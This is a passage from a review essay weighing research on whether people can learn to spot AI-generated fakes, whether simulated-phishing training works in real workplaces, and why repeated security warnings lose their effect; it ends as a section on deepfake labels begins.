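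Stockner and colleagues found an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent across experiments that tried to improve detection of fake faces, compared with 56.1 per cent across all the studies. If participants had no bias towards answering "real" or "fake", d' would rise from about 0.3 to 0.6. Diel and colleagues found 65.1 per cent for such experiments across all media, but their figure is weaker evidence of what people can learn because it includes help from AI tools and fakes that researchers had exaggerated to make them easier to spot.

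### Cues that stop working

A typical mistake is useful evidence only if fakes contain it much more often than genuine items do. Suppose that 60 per cent of AI pictures of people have a malformed hand, that 2 per cent of real photographs appear to have one because of an odd angle, and that 1 picture in 100 is fake. Seeing a malformed hand then raises the chance that a picture is fake from 1 per cent to about 23 per cent. If the next version of the software gets hands wrong in only 4 per cent of pictures, seeing one raises the chance only to about 2 per cent. Anyone still relying on malformed hands will mostly reject real photographs, as people did when they counted six fingers on Netanyahu's hand.

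The opposite mistake is to treat a normal hand as a sign that an image is real. With the older software, a normal hand more than halved the odds that an image was fake, but with the newer software it barely changes them.

There are signs that this is already happening. The viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues also judged two slightly older collections of deepfakes, most of which altered a face or made it talk. They caught 74.5 per cent of the fakes in one and 69.8 per cent in the other, but only 52.6 per cent of the new ones. Their accuracy on real clips was between 73 and 76 per cent throughout. Their d' was between 1.1 and 1.4 for the older collections and about 0.8 for the new fakes.

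However, the new clips differ from the old ones in type as well as age, because the software made the whole scene. A new generator can also be worse than an old one. Kamali and colleagues point out that the StyleGAN3 faces in Chen's experiment had more obvious faults than faces from the older StyleGAN2.

No published study appears to have run the obvious test, which is to train people on today's fakes and test them on next year's. The analysts, the super-recognisers and Geissler's participants were all tested on images made with much the same software as the examples they had learned from. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from the literature up to the end of 2023 and found that none of the experiments retested people later. The two-week test by Geissler and colleagues therefore improves on most earlier work, but it used images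 from the same collection as the first test.

The nearest equivalent involves software instead of people. Shykula and colleagues tested nine automatic detectors trained on a set of face manipulations from 2019. On a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, the detectors scored from 76 to 94 on one of the older collections and from 44 to 70 on the new clips. People may generalise better, since someone who learns that generators often get physics wrong can look for physical errors they were never shown. But newer generators also make fewer of these errors.

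*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) suggests that exposure may help people keep up without training. In the study by Xue and colleagues, people who used AI tools more often were better at judging videos. Among the intelligence analysts, those who rarely used generative AI called 40.5 per cent of real images fake before the training, compared with 18.5 per cent for daily users. These groups had only about ten people each, and daily users may differ in other ways, such as being younger. Still, if using the tools does teach people what their output looks like, continued use would keep that knowledge current as the tools change, while a list of tips would need updating.

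### Confidence and long sessions

Being able to spot fakes protects people only if they also know when they can't. Xue and colleagues measured three kinds of overconfidence. Before watching, participants expected to judge 61.9 per cent of the videos correctly, and they got 62.5 per cent right. Their average certainty in individual judgements, 63.7 per cent, was also close to their accuracy. They mainly erred in comparing themselves with others, ranking themselves on average almost 13 places too high among an imagined 100 adults.

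Some participants greatly overestimated their ability and others underestimated it, which the averages don't show. The worst quarter expected to get 59 per cent right and got 45, while the best quarter expected 64 and got 82. Luck explains some of this, because each person judged 18 videos and some landed in the bottom quarter through bad guesses. But the gaps still suggest that confidence is a poor guide to whether someone can spot a fake.

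Participants who were more certain about particular videos than their accuracy justified said they were more likely to send them to family or friends. The other two kinds of overconfidence had no clear link with sharing when the researchers considered all three together. Excess certainty went with more sharing of videos participants took for human-made, but less sharing of those they took for AI. This is a correlation, and participants were stating intentions, but a sensible reading is that certainty makes people act on their judgement, whether it is right or wrong.

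Training could do harm if it raised confidence more than skill. In the first experiment by Geissler and colleagues, people who practised with feedback reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100, compared with 68 for the untrained group, but caught no more fakes. The difference in confidence could be due to chance. Training that made people trust their eyes less, and so led them to check, might even be more useful than training that made them slightly better at spotting fakes.

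People may also get worse the longer they judge. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, asked 504 people to judge news fragments, some written by journalists and some by older language models. Accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2 per cent over the first ten fragments to 60.9 per cent over fragments 21 to 30, while accuracy at telling AI text from human text stayed at about 56 per cent. Loth and colleagues take the decline as a sign of fatigue, but warn that it is only a descriptive trend.

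It is weak evidence even for that. The 504 participants made 2,438 judgements, fewer than five each on average, so only a small minority can have reached a 21st fragment. The late figure therefore covers only the people who kept going, who may differ from the full group behind the early figure. A proper test would follow the same people through the whole session.

Effort does seem to help, though. In the same study, people who took more than 34 seconds over a fragment judged whether the news was real correctly 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for quicker answers. Some of that gap may reflect which fragments people chose to linger on. Even if care explains all of it, spending 34 seconds on each of 100 items a day would take almost an hour, the kind of burden Herley thought people were right to refuse.

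### The missing experiment

Finding out whether people can learn to recognise AI fakes requires a trial that runs for months. Researchers would randomly assign people to training or no training, then test both groups straight away, after three months and after a year. The later tests would include fakes from the generators used in the training and from generators released since.

Testing people on both old and new fakes would show why a gain from training had disappeared. If trained people still did better than untrained people on the old fakes but not on the new ones, they would have remembered cues that don't work on the new fakes, and training would need updating for each generation of software. If they had lost their advantage on both, they would have forgotten what they learned. The test would show that people can learn to recognise AI fakes in general only if trained people kept an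 advantage on the new fakes without rejecting more genuine items.

The mix of items should also resemble ordinary life. Geissler and colleagues showed people twice as many fakes as real images, which rewards suspicion. At a rate of 1 fake in 100, a participant judging 100 items would see only one fake, so a trial would need about 2,000 people to collect 2,000 judgements of fakes. Participants could judge a few items at a time over several weeks, which would reduce fatigue.

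The size of the advantage would also matter. In the experiments by Geissler and colleagues, the best-trained group reached a d' of about 1.8 on the day of the training. The reader in the inbox example has about the same skill, and would need a much higher d', about 3, for half of the messages they flag to be fake.

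## Whether phishing training works in real inboxes

Phishing training is the longest-running test so far of whether people adapt to deception. For almost two decades, organisations have sent their own staff fake phishing emails, trained those who clicked, and sent more. Staff don't know which messages are tests and have other work to do, so their behaviour is a better guide to ordinary life than the answers of people who know they are looking for fakes.

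Most of these programmes use embedded training, which shows a page only to employees who click the link in a simulated email. The page explains that the email was a test and how to spot phishing emails.

### Why the early results looked good

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did much of the early work on phishing training. Kumaraguru (2009), in *PhishGuru*, complained that organisations expected people to seek out security advice. The PhishGuru system instead showed people a short cartoon with advice when they had just fallen for a simulated attack. Lorrie Cranor, who supervised the work, said in Scientific American that abstract knowledge of phishing seemed to protect people very little, while being fooled offered a "teachable moment".

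*Protecting People from Phishing* (Kumaraguru, Rhee and colleagues, 2007) found in a laboratory study that embedded training worked better than the security notices firms usually sent. People at a Portuguese internet provider did better two days after the training and kept the improvement after a week, according to slides from Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory. *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues, 2009) followed 515 people and found that they retained what they had learned after 28 days. The training, called PhishGuru, also left them as willing as before to click on links in legitimate emails. They caught more fakes without doubting more genuine messages, as the hopeful position predicts.

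Some of this evidence came from role-play. In one laboratory study, volunteers acted out handling an inbox, with only 14 people in each of three groups, according to Dr. Dobb's. Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, objected that students imagining what they would do are a poor guide to how employees behave. Their own randomised workplace trial found no significant benefit from training over three rounds of simulated phishing emails.

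### The hospital trial

The largest randomised trial covered more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, an American medical centre, over eight months of 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues published the results in 2025 in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*.

The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people. Everyone got one simulated phishing email a month from a set of ten, in varying order. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page. The page gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them, as either plain text or a set of questions to answer. In the control group, employees who clicked saw only an error message.

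The table shows the share of recipients who clicked on each email. The last column averages the four trained groups.

| Subject of the email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
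| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

On average, training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points. With so many employees, this is very unlikely to be chance, but it is far smaller than the differences between emails. Training made almost no difference to clicks on the email that fooled the most people. A control group is essential because emails differ so much. If the hospital had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June, it would have recorded a fall of about 29 points even without any training.

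The hospital also requires all staff to take a general security course every year. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked on at least one phishing link. Ho and colleagues point out that embedded training misses most of the people who need it, because it only trains those who fall for that month's email.

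Employees who clicked on a phishing link also spent little time on the training. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the type of page, between 37 and 51 per cent of sessions lasted no measurable time, and employees formally completed only 24 per cent. They completed their first session no more often than later ones, so boredom with repetition doesn't seem to be the reason.

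The trial's most encouraging result was that employees who answered all the questions on an interactive training page were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test than those who left one unfinished. But the hospital didn't decide at random who finished. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with, and so would have clicked less even without the training.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a partial answer. Employees who finished a plain-text page did no better than those who abandoned one, so carefulness alone can't explain the gain among those who finished interactive training. This answer is weaker than it looks because finishing a plain page takes only a scroll and a click, while finishing an interactive one means answering every question, which puts off more people. Employees finished 32.6 per cent of the general text pages but only 15.6 per cent of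 the general interactive ones, so those who finished the interactive pages are probably a more unusual group. Even if the teaching produced the whole 19 per cent gain and the hospital could get everyone to finish, the average click rate would fall only from about 14 per cent to about 11.

### Reminders and false reassurance

In an earlier trial, embedded training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month trial in which 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for one, and the other half did not. The half with training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the half without, and took dangerous steps, such as entering a password, 27 per cent more often.

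A survey after the trial suggested a reason. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43 per cent said that it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the survey completed it, so this is weak evidence. In interviews for a later study, one employee also described the training page as something the IT department had built to protect staff.

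*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested which part of embedded training makes it effective. Over six weeks, 4,554 employees received three simulated phishing emails. Among employees who failed at least one test, 7.9 per cent of those given no training fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7 per cent of those who saw a training page. A third group got no lesson, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. In that group, 1.5 per cent fell for all three. Lain and colleagues concluded that embedded training helps by reminding people that phishing exists, and that the content of the lesson adds little.

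The percentages represent only ten, one and two people. The warning email was both a reminder and a threat, and the researchers didn't test a reminder without a threat. The interviews support the researchers' interpretation, though. Almost none of the 25 employees they spoke to had gone through the training page. One said they closed it as soon as they knew it was a test. The few who had read it already knew the advice but had still fallen for the emails, which they blamed on the volume of messages and the pressure to get through them.

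The trials may disagree partly because training acts as a reminder that fades. The gap between simulated emails was a few weeks in the six-week trial, a month at the hospital and about two months in the 15-month trial. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and in the 15-month trial the training did harm. But there was only one trial at each interval, and the trials used different pages and, at the hospital, a different workforce. Fading would also explain only why a benefit disappears, so the harm needs some other cause, such as false reassurance. This comparison also leaves open whether people stop noticing reminders that come too often.

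### People who keep clicking

If embedded training taught people much, those who had just clicked on a simulated phishing email should do better on the next one. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) looked for this improvement in 192,840 simulated emails that a large research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for those who hadn't clicked.

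This gap could mean that clicking makes people more likely to click again, even when a lesson follows. It could also mean that some people are always more likely to click, because of their job or habits. Hydari and colleagues used statistical models to separate the two explanations. With no adjustment for past behaviour or lasting differences between people, an earlier click appears to raise the chance of another by 11.6 percentage points. Their main model reduces this to 7.1 points, which would mean that lasting differences explain only about two-fifths of the apparent effect. Their most cautious model reduces it to 1.4 points, and they base on that model their claim that lasting differences may account for 85 to 90 per cent. So it is plausible, but not certain, that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people.

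In both models, the remaining effect was that clicking and then seeing the lesson made the next click slightly more likely. The university showed the lesson to everyone who clicked, so the study can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. The effect was about 4 points when the two emails had no tricks in common, such as urgency or the promise of money, and about 11 points when they used the same ones. If people had learned from the first email, they should have done best on a similar one.

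The hospital's figures also suggest that clicking is widespread rather than confined to a few employees. If every employee had been equally easy to fool, roughly 65 per cent would have clicked at least once and about 6 per cent at least three times. The actual figures were 56 and 9.8 per cent. Some people are clearly more vulnerable, but a firm that retrained only its repeat clickers would leave out most of the people who will click next year.

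### Studies that found a benefit

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reported one of the clearest successes for phishing training. They followed about 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before going back to normal work. The share of simulated emails that succeeded fell from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last three months of the year.

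The researchers suggested that this programme worked better than earlier ones because its course was compulsory. But every employee took part, so there was no comparison group. The emails also changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36 per cent. If the autumn emails were easier to spot, that could have produced the same drop.

Tóth and colleagues also stress that about 70 per cent of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. That doesn't show that they learned, because most people who make a rare mistake don't repeat it within a year. In the 15-month trial, 69 per cent of the people who clicked once never clicked again, even though half of the staff had no training and the trained half did worse.

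The study has one better sign of adaptation. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks. Some experience with the company or its tests seems to protect people, though newcomers also know less about what a normal email from their employer looks like.

By contrast, Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reported no significant effect from a randomised trial at an American financial technology firm. Staff took a lecture course, the same lectures with interactive exercises, or no training, and then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Only 462 of the 12,511 people analysed were untrained, because the firm had to train nearly everyone to meet its legal obligations. With a group that small and a click rate of about 10 per cent, chance alone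 could move the result by nearly 3 percentage points either way. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it could not have detected one the size of the hospital's.

The early optimism and the later disappointment are therefore compatible. Laboratory volunteers read the lesson, for 15 minutes in one study, while employees close the page. According to Ho and colleagues, some of the field studies that reported large gains compared staff with their own earlier results and had no true control group, so the gains could have come from easier emails rather than better judgement.

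### Rare threats are easier to miss

Phishing emails that get past spam filters are rare, and their rarity makes them harder to spot. People searching for something, such as a weapon in X-ray images of luggage, miss a larger share of cases when it appears rarely than when it appears often. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Signal detection theory offers one explanation. A person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should call a message fake only if the evidence against it outweighs the odds that it is genuine. In the bell-curve model, the best criterion is

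c = ln(genuine messages ÷ fakes) ÷ d'

The reader in the inbox example has a d' of about 1.8. If half of all messages are fake, the best c is 0 and the reader catches 82 per cent of the fakes. If 1 message in 100 is fake, the best c is about 2.6 and the reader catches only 5 per cent, with the same skill. Most people would be more suspicious than that, since missing a fake is usually worse than doubting a genuine message. But even if the reader treats a missed fake as 20 times worse than a false alarm, they catch only about 50 per cent of the fakes.

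Simulated phishing makes fake emails more common, which may be why reminders help. Some of the employees Lain and colleagues interviewed thought real phishing hardly ever reached them at work and that most of what they saw was tests. One who had fallen for two of the three simulated emails was confident that they had never received a real one at work. If tests work by raising people's estimate of how common phishing is, they make people quicker to suspect an email but no better at telling fakes from genuine emails. Staff should then also become warier of genuine emails, and the benefit should disappear when the tests stop.

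The recent trials can't confirm this, because none varied the number of simulated emails between groups or compared how trained and untrained staff treated genuine ones. Even the hospital's 1.7 points could come entirely from people clicking less on all emails, genuine ones included. Kumaraguru did check genuine emails, but in a much smaller study.

### What AI-written emails change

Training pages commonly tell people to look for spelling mistakes, strange web addresses and a sense of urgency. AI-written emails needn't contain spelling mistakes. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 386,000 malicious emails in 2024 that attributed 4.7 per cent to AI. The share has presumably grown since.

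None of the large trials was designed to test AI-written emails, but the one at the financial technology firm suggests what happens when the clues disappear. Rozema and Davis rated their emails on a NIST scale, on which an email is hard to spot if it contains few visible errors and fits the recipient's work. Staff clicked on 7.0 per cent of the easy emails and 15.0 per cent of the hard ones. With AI, removing the errors takes almost no effort. Making an email fit the recipient's work requires some knowledge of the firm, though AI can help a criminal collect and use whatever the firm has published.

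At the hospital, how well an email fit the workplace seems to have mattered most. The emails about the dress code and the vacation policy fooled more than a quarter of staff, trained or not, while the two about passwords and logins fooled fewer than 4 per cent even in the control group. Account warnings are among the oldest phishing tricks, and staff may have learned to distrust them over the years. That would be real adaptation, but it didn't carry over to unfamiliar stories. Tóth and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Urgency and appeals to authority made no measurable difference to whether people fell for an email, perhaps because staff already knew these tricks. Emails fooled slightly more people if they seemed to come from inside the company, used the recipient's name or asked for help.

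If people learn to recognise scams one story at a time, AI favours criminals, who can produce new stories faster than training departments can describe the old ones. Better courses may not change this. Qu and colleagues built one that covers deepfakes and AI-written messages and tested it on 51 students. After half an hour, students who used it scored 93 per cent on a quiz, compared with 85 per cent for a commercial course and 82 per cent for no course. But the quiz tested knowledge, and the employees who fell for every simulated email in the six-week trial already knew the rules.

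### Tricking one's own staff

An employer that sends simulated phishing emails is also deceiving its staff, and they may trust it somewhat less as a result. Ho and colleagues list burdens that other researchers have described, including stress, lost time, fatigue from constant reminders, and less confidence among staff that they can cope. The work they cite includes a 2020 analysis of simulated campaigns by Melanie Volkamer, Angela Sasse and Franziska Boehm, and a 2024 case study of employees' stress by Markus Schöps, Sasse and others.

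Most of the 25 employees interviewed after the six-week trial thought the phishing tests were a good idea, and some were relieved to have made their mistake with a harmless email. They may not be typical, though. Their company had run such tests for years, and only these 25 out of about 200 agreed to talk. People who felt humiliated had good reason to decline. Even among the volunteers, some objected to compulsory training as a burden on top of their work.

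The most realistic tests carry the greatest risk. During the 15-month trial, the company planned a simulated email from a criminal posing as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion internally. Voice cloning has made this type of fraud easier, so it is the one firms now have the most reason to rehearse.

The hospital's results suggest that phishing training could also make employees distrust real announcements. Its most effective test emails imitated the announcements that a personnel department sends all the time. An employee who clicks on a message about vacation and gets a lecture has a reason to doubt the next real one. If enough employees react that way, the employer has created in its own office the general doubt that people who hold the third position fear. Nobody has measured whether they do, though a company could easily check by counting how many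 people open its genuine announcements.

### The case for training people to report

Defenders of simulated phishing can reply that clicks are the wrong measure. A criminal often needs only one click to get into a company's network. If the same email reaches 100 employees and each has a 10 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that nobody clicks is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Training that lowers each person's risk to 8.3 per cent raises that chance to only about 1 in 5,800. But a quick report from just one employee lets the security team delete the email from every other inbox.

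The best evidence that reporting works comes from the 15-month trial, in which the company had added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10 per cent of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that an attack on 100 people would produce 8 to 25 reports, very probably including one in the first five minutes. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout. In the last five months, their reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

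Reporting also limits the harm from false alarms. Of the 7,191 real emails that staff reported, 3,531 were harmless and another 2,371 were only spam. Without a reporting system, people this suspicious would ignore a lot of messages. Here software checked most of the reports, leaving about 1.5 a day for the IT department. An employee who isn't sure whether a message is genuine can pass it on instead of deciding alone.

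It is much less clear that simulated phishing makes people report more. In their poster *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) said that interactive training raised reporting by 37 per cent over no training. The poster seems to cover an earlier stage of their project, with about 4,000 staff, and their full trial found no significant effect on reporting. In the six-week trial, the promise of a box of chocolates made no difference either, and several employees said they didn't need a reward for doing their job. Ho and colleagues didn't study reporting, because hospital staff had several ways to do it.

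Hydari and colleagues found some support for teaching people to report suspicious emails. When the lesson page urged reporting and also explained how scammers play on emotions, the extra risk of a second click fell from about 6 percentage points to almost nothing. They had only 17 emails and pages to compare, though, so some other difference between the pages could be responsible. Only a minority of people seem to report habitually. University staff who had reported one simulated email reported the next 43 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for everyone else.

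Reporting has limits as a defence against AI. It works best when a criminal sends nearly the same message to many people, because one report then protects the rest. If software writes a different email for each employee, the security team has to recognise that the messages belong together. If a caller imitates the chief executive's voice to one finance officer, nobody else has a chance to report it. Even with identical emails, someone reported the email before anyone clicked in only 36 to 55 per cent of the cases that Rozema and Davis examined.

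A company can install a reporting button and thank people for using it without tricking anyone. Lain and colleagues suggest replacing surprise tests with drills, in which staff receive an email labelled as an exercise and practise reporting it. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends investing first in technical protection, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. Both protect passwords even when the email is convincing, but neither stops an employee from paying a false invoice.

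### The trial that would settle it

In the trials so far, the untrained groups also received simulated phishing emails, so the trials measure what the lesson adds to those emails but not the effect of the emails themselves. A decisive trial would need a group that received no simulated emails until a final round of testing.

Researchers would run the trial for at least a year in several organisations and randomly assign staff to that group or one of three others. One would get simulated emails with a training page, the method most firms use now. Another would get openly announced drills. The last would take interactive lessons during working hours. To remove the doubt about the hospital's 19 per cent, the researchers would count everyone assigned to the lessons, including people who never finished.

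Current AI should write some of the final emails from public information about the organisation, and the researchers should record clicks, passwords entered and reports made. They should also track how staff treat genuine announcements and requests. With one test email per person, detecting a benefit as small as the hospital's would take about 6,000 people in each group. Several emails per person would reduce that number. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends publishing how many people the researchers assigned, trained, followed up and analysed, so that readers can see who left the company or which department dropped out.

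If trained staff resisted more of the AI-written emails three months after their last lesson, and handled genuine messages as readily as before, people would have fully adapted. If the gain lasted only as long as the tests or drills continued, companies would have to weigh it against the staff time that Herley thought such efforts waste. If trained staff clicked less on fakes but also left more of their employer's real messages unanswered, the training would only have taught them to trust less.

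## Whether warnings keep working when they are repeated

The phishing trials suggest that reminders help for a while, which is a reason to repeat them, but people may stop reading a reminder that comes every day. Security researchers have studied this problem for years, using warnings about dangerous websites and risky apps. Their results are the best available guide to how people will treat labels on AI content and alerts about AI fraud.

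### Why people stop responding

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports that biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, even single-celled protozoa. Habituation saves energy, since an animal that reacted to every harmless noise would have little left for real threats.

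When people first see a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it. The brain automatically compares similar things with this model, and people pay less attention to those that match. Each repetition strengthens the model. If people don't see the warning for a while, the model fades and some of their attention returns. A warning that looks new gets attention again because it doesn't match the model. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues conclude that people who tune out warnings aren't being careless, because the process is unconscious.

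From the outside, fatigue and distrust can look just like habituation. A tired person responds less to everything, including things they have never seen before. Someone who has met many false alarms may read a warning attentively and not believe it. (People may also believe a warning and still decide that obeying it takes too much effort, as Herley argued.)

| Cause | What people respond to less | What should bring the response back |
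|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The repeated warning and others that look like it | A break, or a new appearance |
| Fatigue | Everything, including new warnings | Rest |
| Learned distrust | Warnings from the same source, whatever they look like | A run of warnings that prove right |

The cause matters because redesigning a warning helps only if people have stopped noticing it.

### Brain scans and an app store

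Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance. It held attention better, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements. Samples in this research are small, and a 2016 journal article from the same group on its imaging work had 25 participants.

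A single session can't show whether attention recovers overnight, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 young adults on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Participants saw 260 images each day for three seconds each, including 160 images of warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest appeared with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also included 20 new images each day to separate habituation from fatigue, because tired participants would have responded less to the new images too.

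On the first day, participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in each warning. By the fifth day the average was 7.35, a drop of about 19%. Attention partly recovered overnight, but apparently by less each time. Attention to warnings whose appearance changed fell more slowly, but recovered no better overnight.

People who look at a warning less may still obey it, because they can recognise it at a glance. The researchers therefore ran a three-week field trial with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday the students had to install and rank three apps from an app store that, unknown to them, the researchers had built. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing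 data, and the students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. They saw an average of 4.7 permission screens a day, about a third of which listed a forbidden permission.

Of the 102 students, 55 always saw the same design and 47 saw one that kept changing. Both groups refused 87 per cent of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, the group with the fixed design refused 55 per cent and the group with the changing design refused 76 per cent.

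In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7 per cent with the fixed design and 1.2 per cent with the changing one. The odds of refusing the next risky app roughly doubled after a break of at least a day, but the increase could be due to chance.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed the risky apps, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it was equally true of both groups. Since only the warning design differed, that is a good reason to attribute the 21-point gap at the end to attention. But it doesn't explain why the group with changing warnings also fell by 11 points. Those students may have stopped believing the warnings, or wanted to finish the task without looking for another app. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether people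 eventually get used to changing warnings.

### Browser warnings that people obey

If people tuned out every warning that fast, web browser warnings would have been useless for years. Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this in *Alice in Warningland*, using data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it. The data covered 25.4 million warnings from the spring and early summer of 2013. The table shows how often people continued to the site despite the warning.

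| Warning | Firefox | Chrome | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% | Very rare |
| The site is a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% | Very rare |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% | Common |

Most people obeyed each of these warnings except Chrome's warning about a site's identity. Earlier laboratory studies had found that far fewer people obeyed warnings. In one, 80 per cent of participants using Firefox ignored a similar identity warning on their bank's website. But 46 per cent of the participants said they had ignored the warnings because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

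The browser figures show that warnings can still work after years of use. They can't rule out that each person obeys warnings a little less over time, because Akhawe and Felt saw too few warnings per user to track changes in individual behavior.

Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had obeyed or ignored a real warning they had just seen. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the situation, and the researchers found no single dominant failure such as habituation. This is limited evidence against habituation, because people can't easily report tuning out if it is automatic, and someone who dismissed a warning without reading it may come up with a reason afterwards.

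### Frequency, false alarms and blocking

Akhawe and Felt's totals for Chrome work out at an average of 1.9 phishing warnings, 2.8 malware warnings and 3.7 identity warnings in about five weeks for each browser that showed any of that type. The students saw more than that in a single day. At first they refused 87 per cent of risky apps, roughly as often as browser users obey phishing warnings. Browser users may obey warnings because they have seen too few to get used to them.

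Browser makers now try to keep warnings rare. Google (2025) tested a Chrome setting that warns people before they open a public website without an encrypted connection. The median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95 per cent of users saw fewer than three. The default that Google planned for October 2026 would warn people only about insecure sites they had never or rarely visited, according to Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025).

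Chrome users ignored 70 per cent of identity warnings but only 23 per cent of malware warnings. They saw only slightly more of the identity warnings, so frequency doesn't explain the gap. False alarms probably explain more of it. Chrome and Firefox base their malware and phishing warnings on a Google list of dangerous sites, which is almost always right. An identity warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often means only that the site's owner has misconfigured the site or let a certificate expire. An earlier study found such errors on 20 per cent of the thousand most popular secure sites.

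Some of the gap between the browsers arose because Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome warned them again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site but visited another nine times would have ignored 50 per cent of the warnings in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs that people tire of common warnings. The most common identity error made up 56 per cent of Chrome's identity warnings, and users ignored it 82 per cent of the time. Expired certificates made up 18 per cent, and users ignored those warnings 57 per cent of the time. About half of those who ignored the common error did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt call this warning fatigue, though the pattern fits habituation to a repeated message better than a general lack of energy. Distrust could also explain it, if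 people had seen the common error on sites that turned out to be fine.

People can also distrust a warning they have rarely seen. The share of malware warnings that Chrome users ignored varied from week to week, between 11 and 25 per cent. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the share rose when a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source, because users trusted the site more than the warning.

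All the browser warnings in the table fill the page, and users have to respond before they can go on. Less intrusive warnings work much worse. In a simulated phishing study of 60 people, the attack succeeded against 90 per cent of those who saw Internet Explorer's non-interrupting warning, 45 per cent of those who saw its blocking warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's blocking warning. In an eye-tracking study, none of 16 people looked at the browser's padlock symbol during normal browsing. People also often leave requests unanswered when they can. Harbach's *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, which used data from more than 100 million Chrome installations, found that users mostly ignored or dismissed websites' requests to know their location or send them notifications.

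Blocking doesn't stop a warning from wearing off, though. The students' permission screens also blocked the installation, and the students obeyed them less and less. Making people click more doesn't seem to help either. Chrome users got past malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one.

### People who believe the label

A browser warning works if people leave the site, whereas people can still watch a labeled deepfake and are supposed to disregard what they saw. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people can do this.

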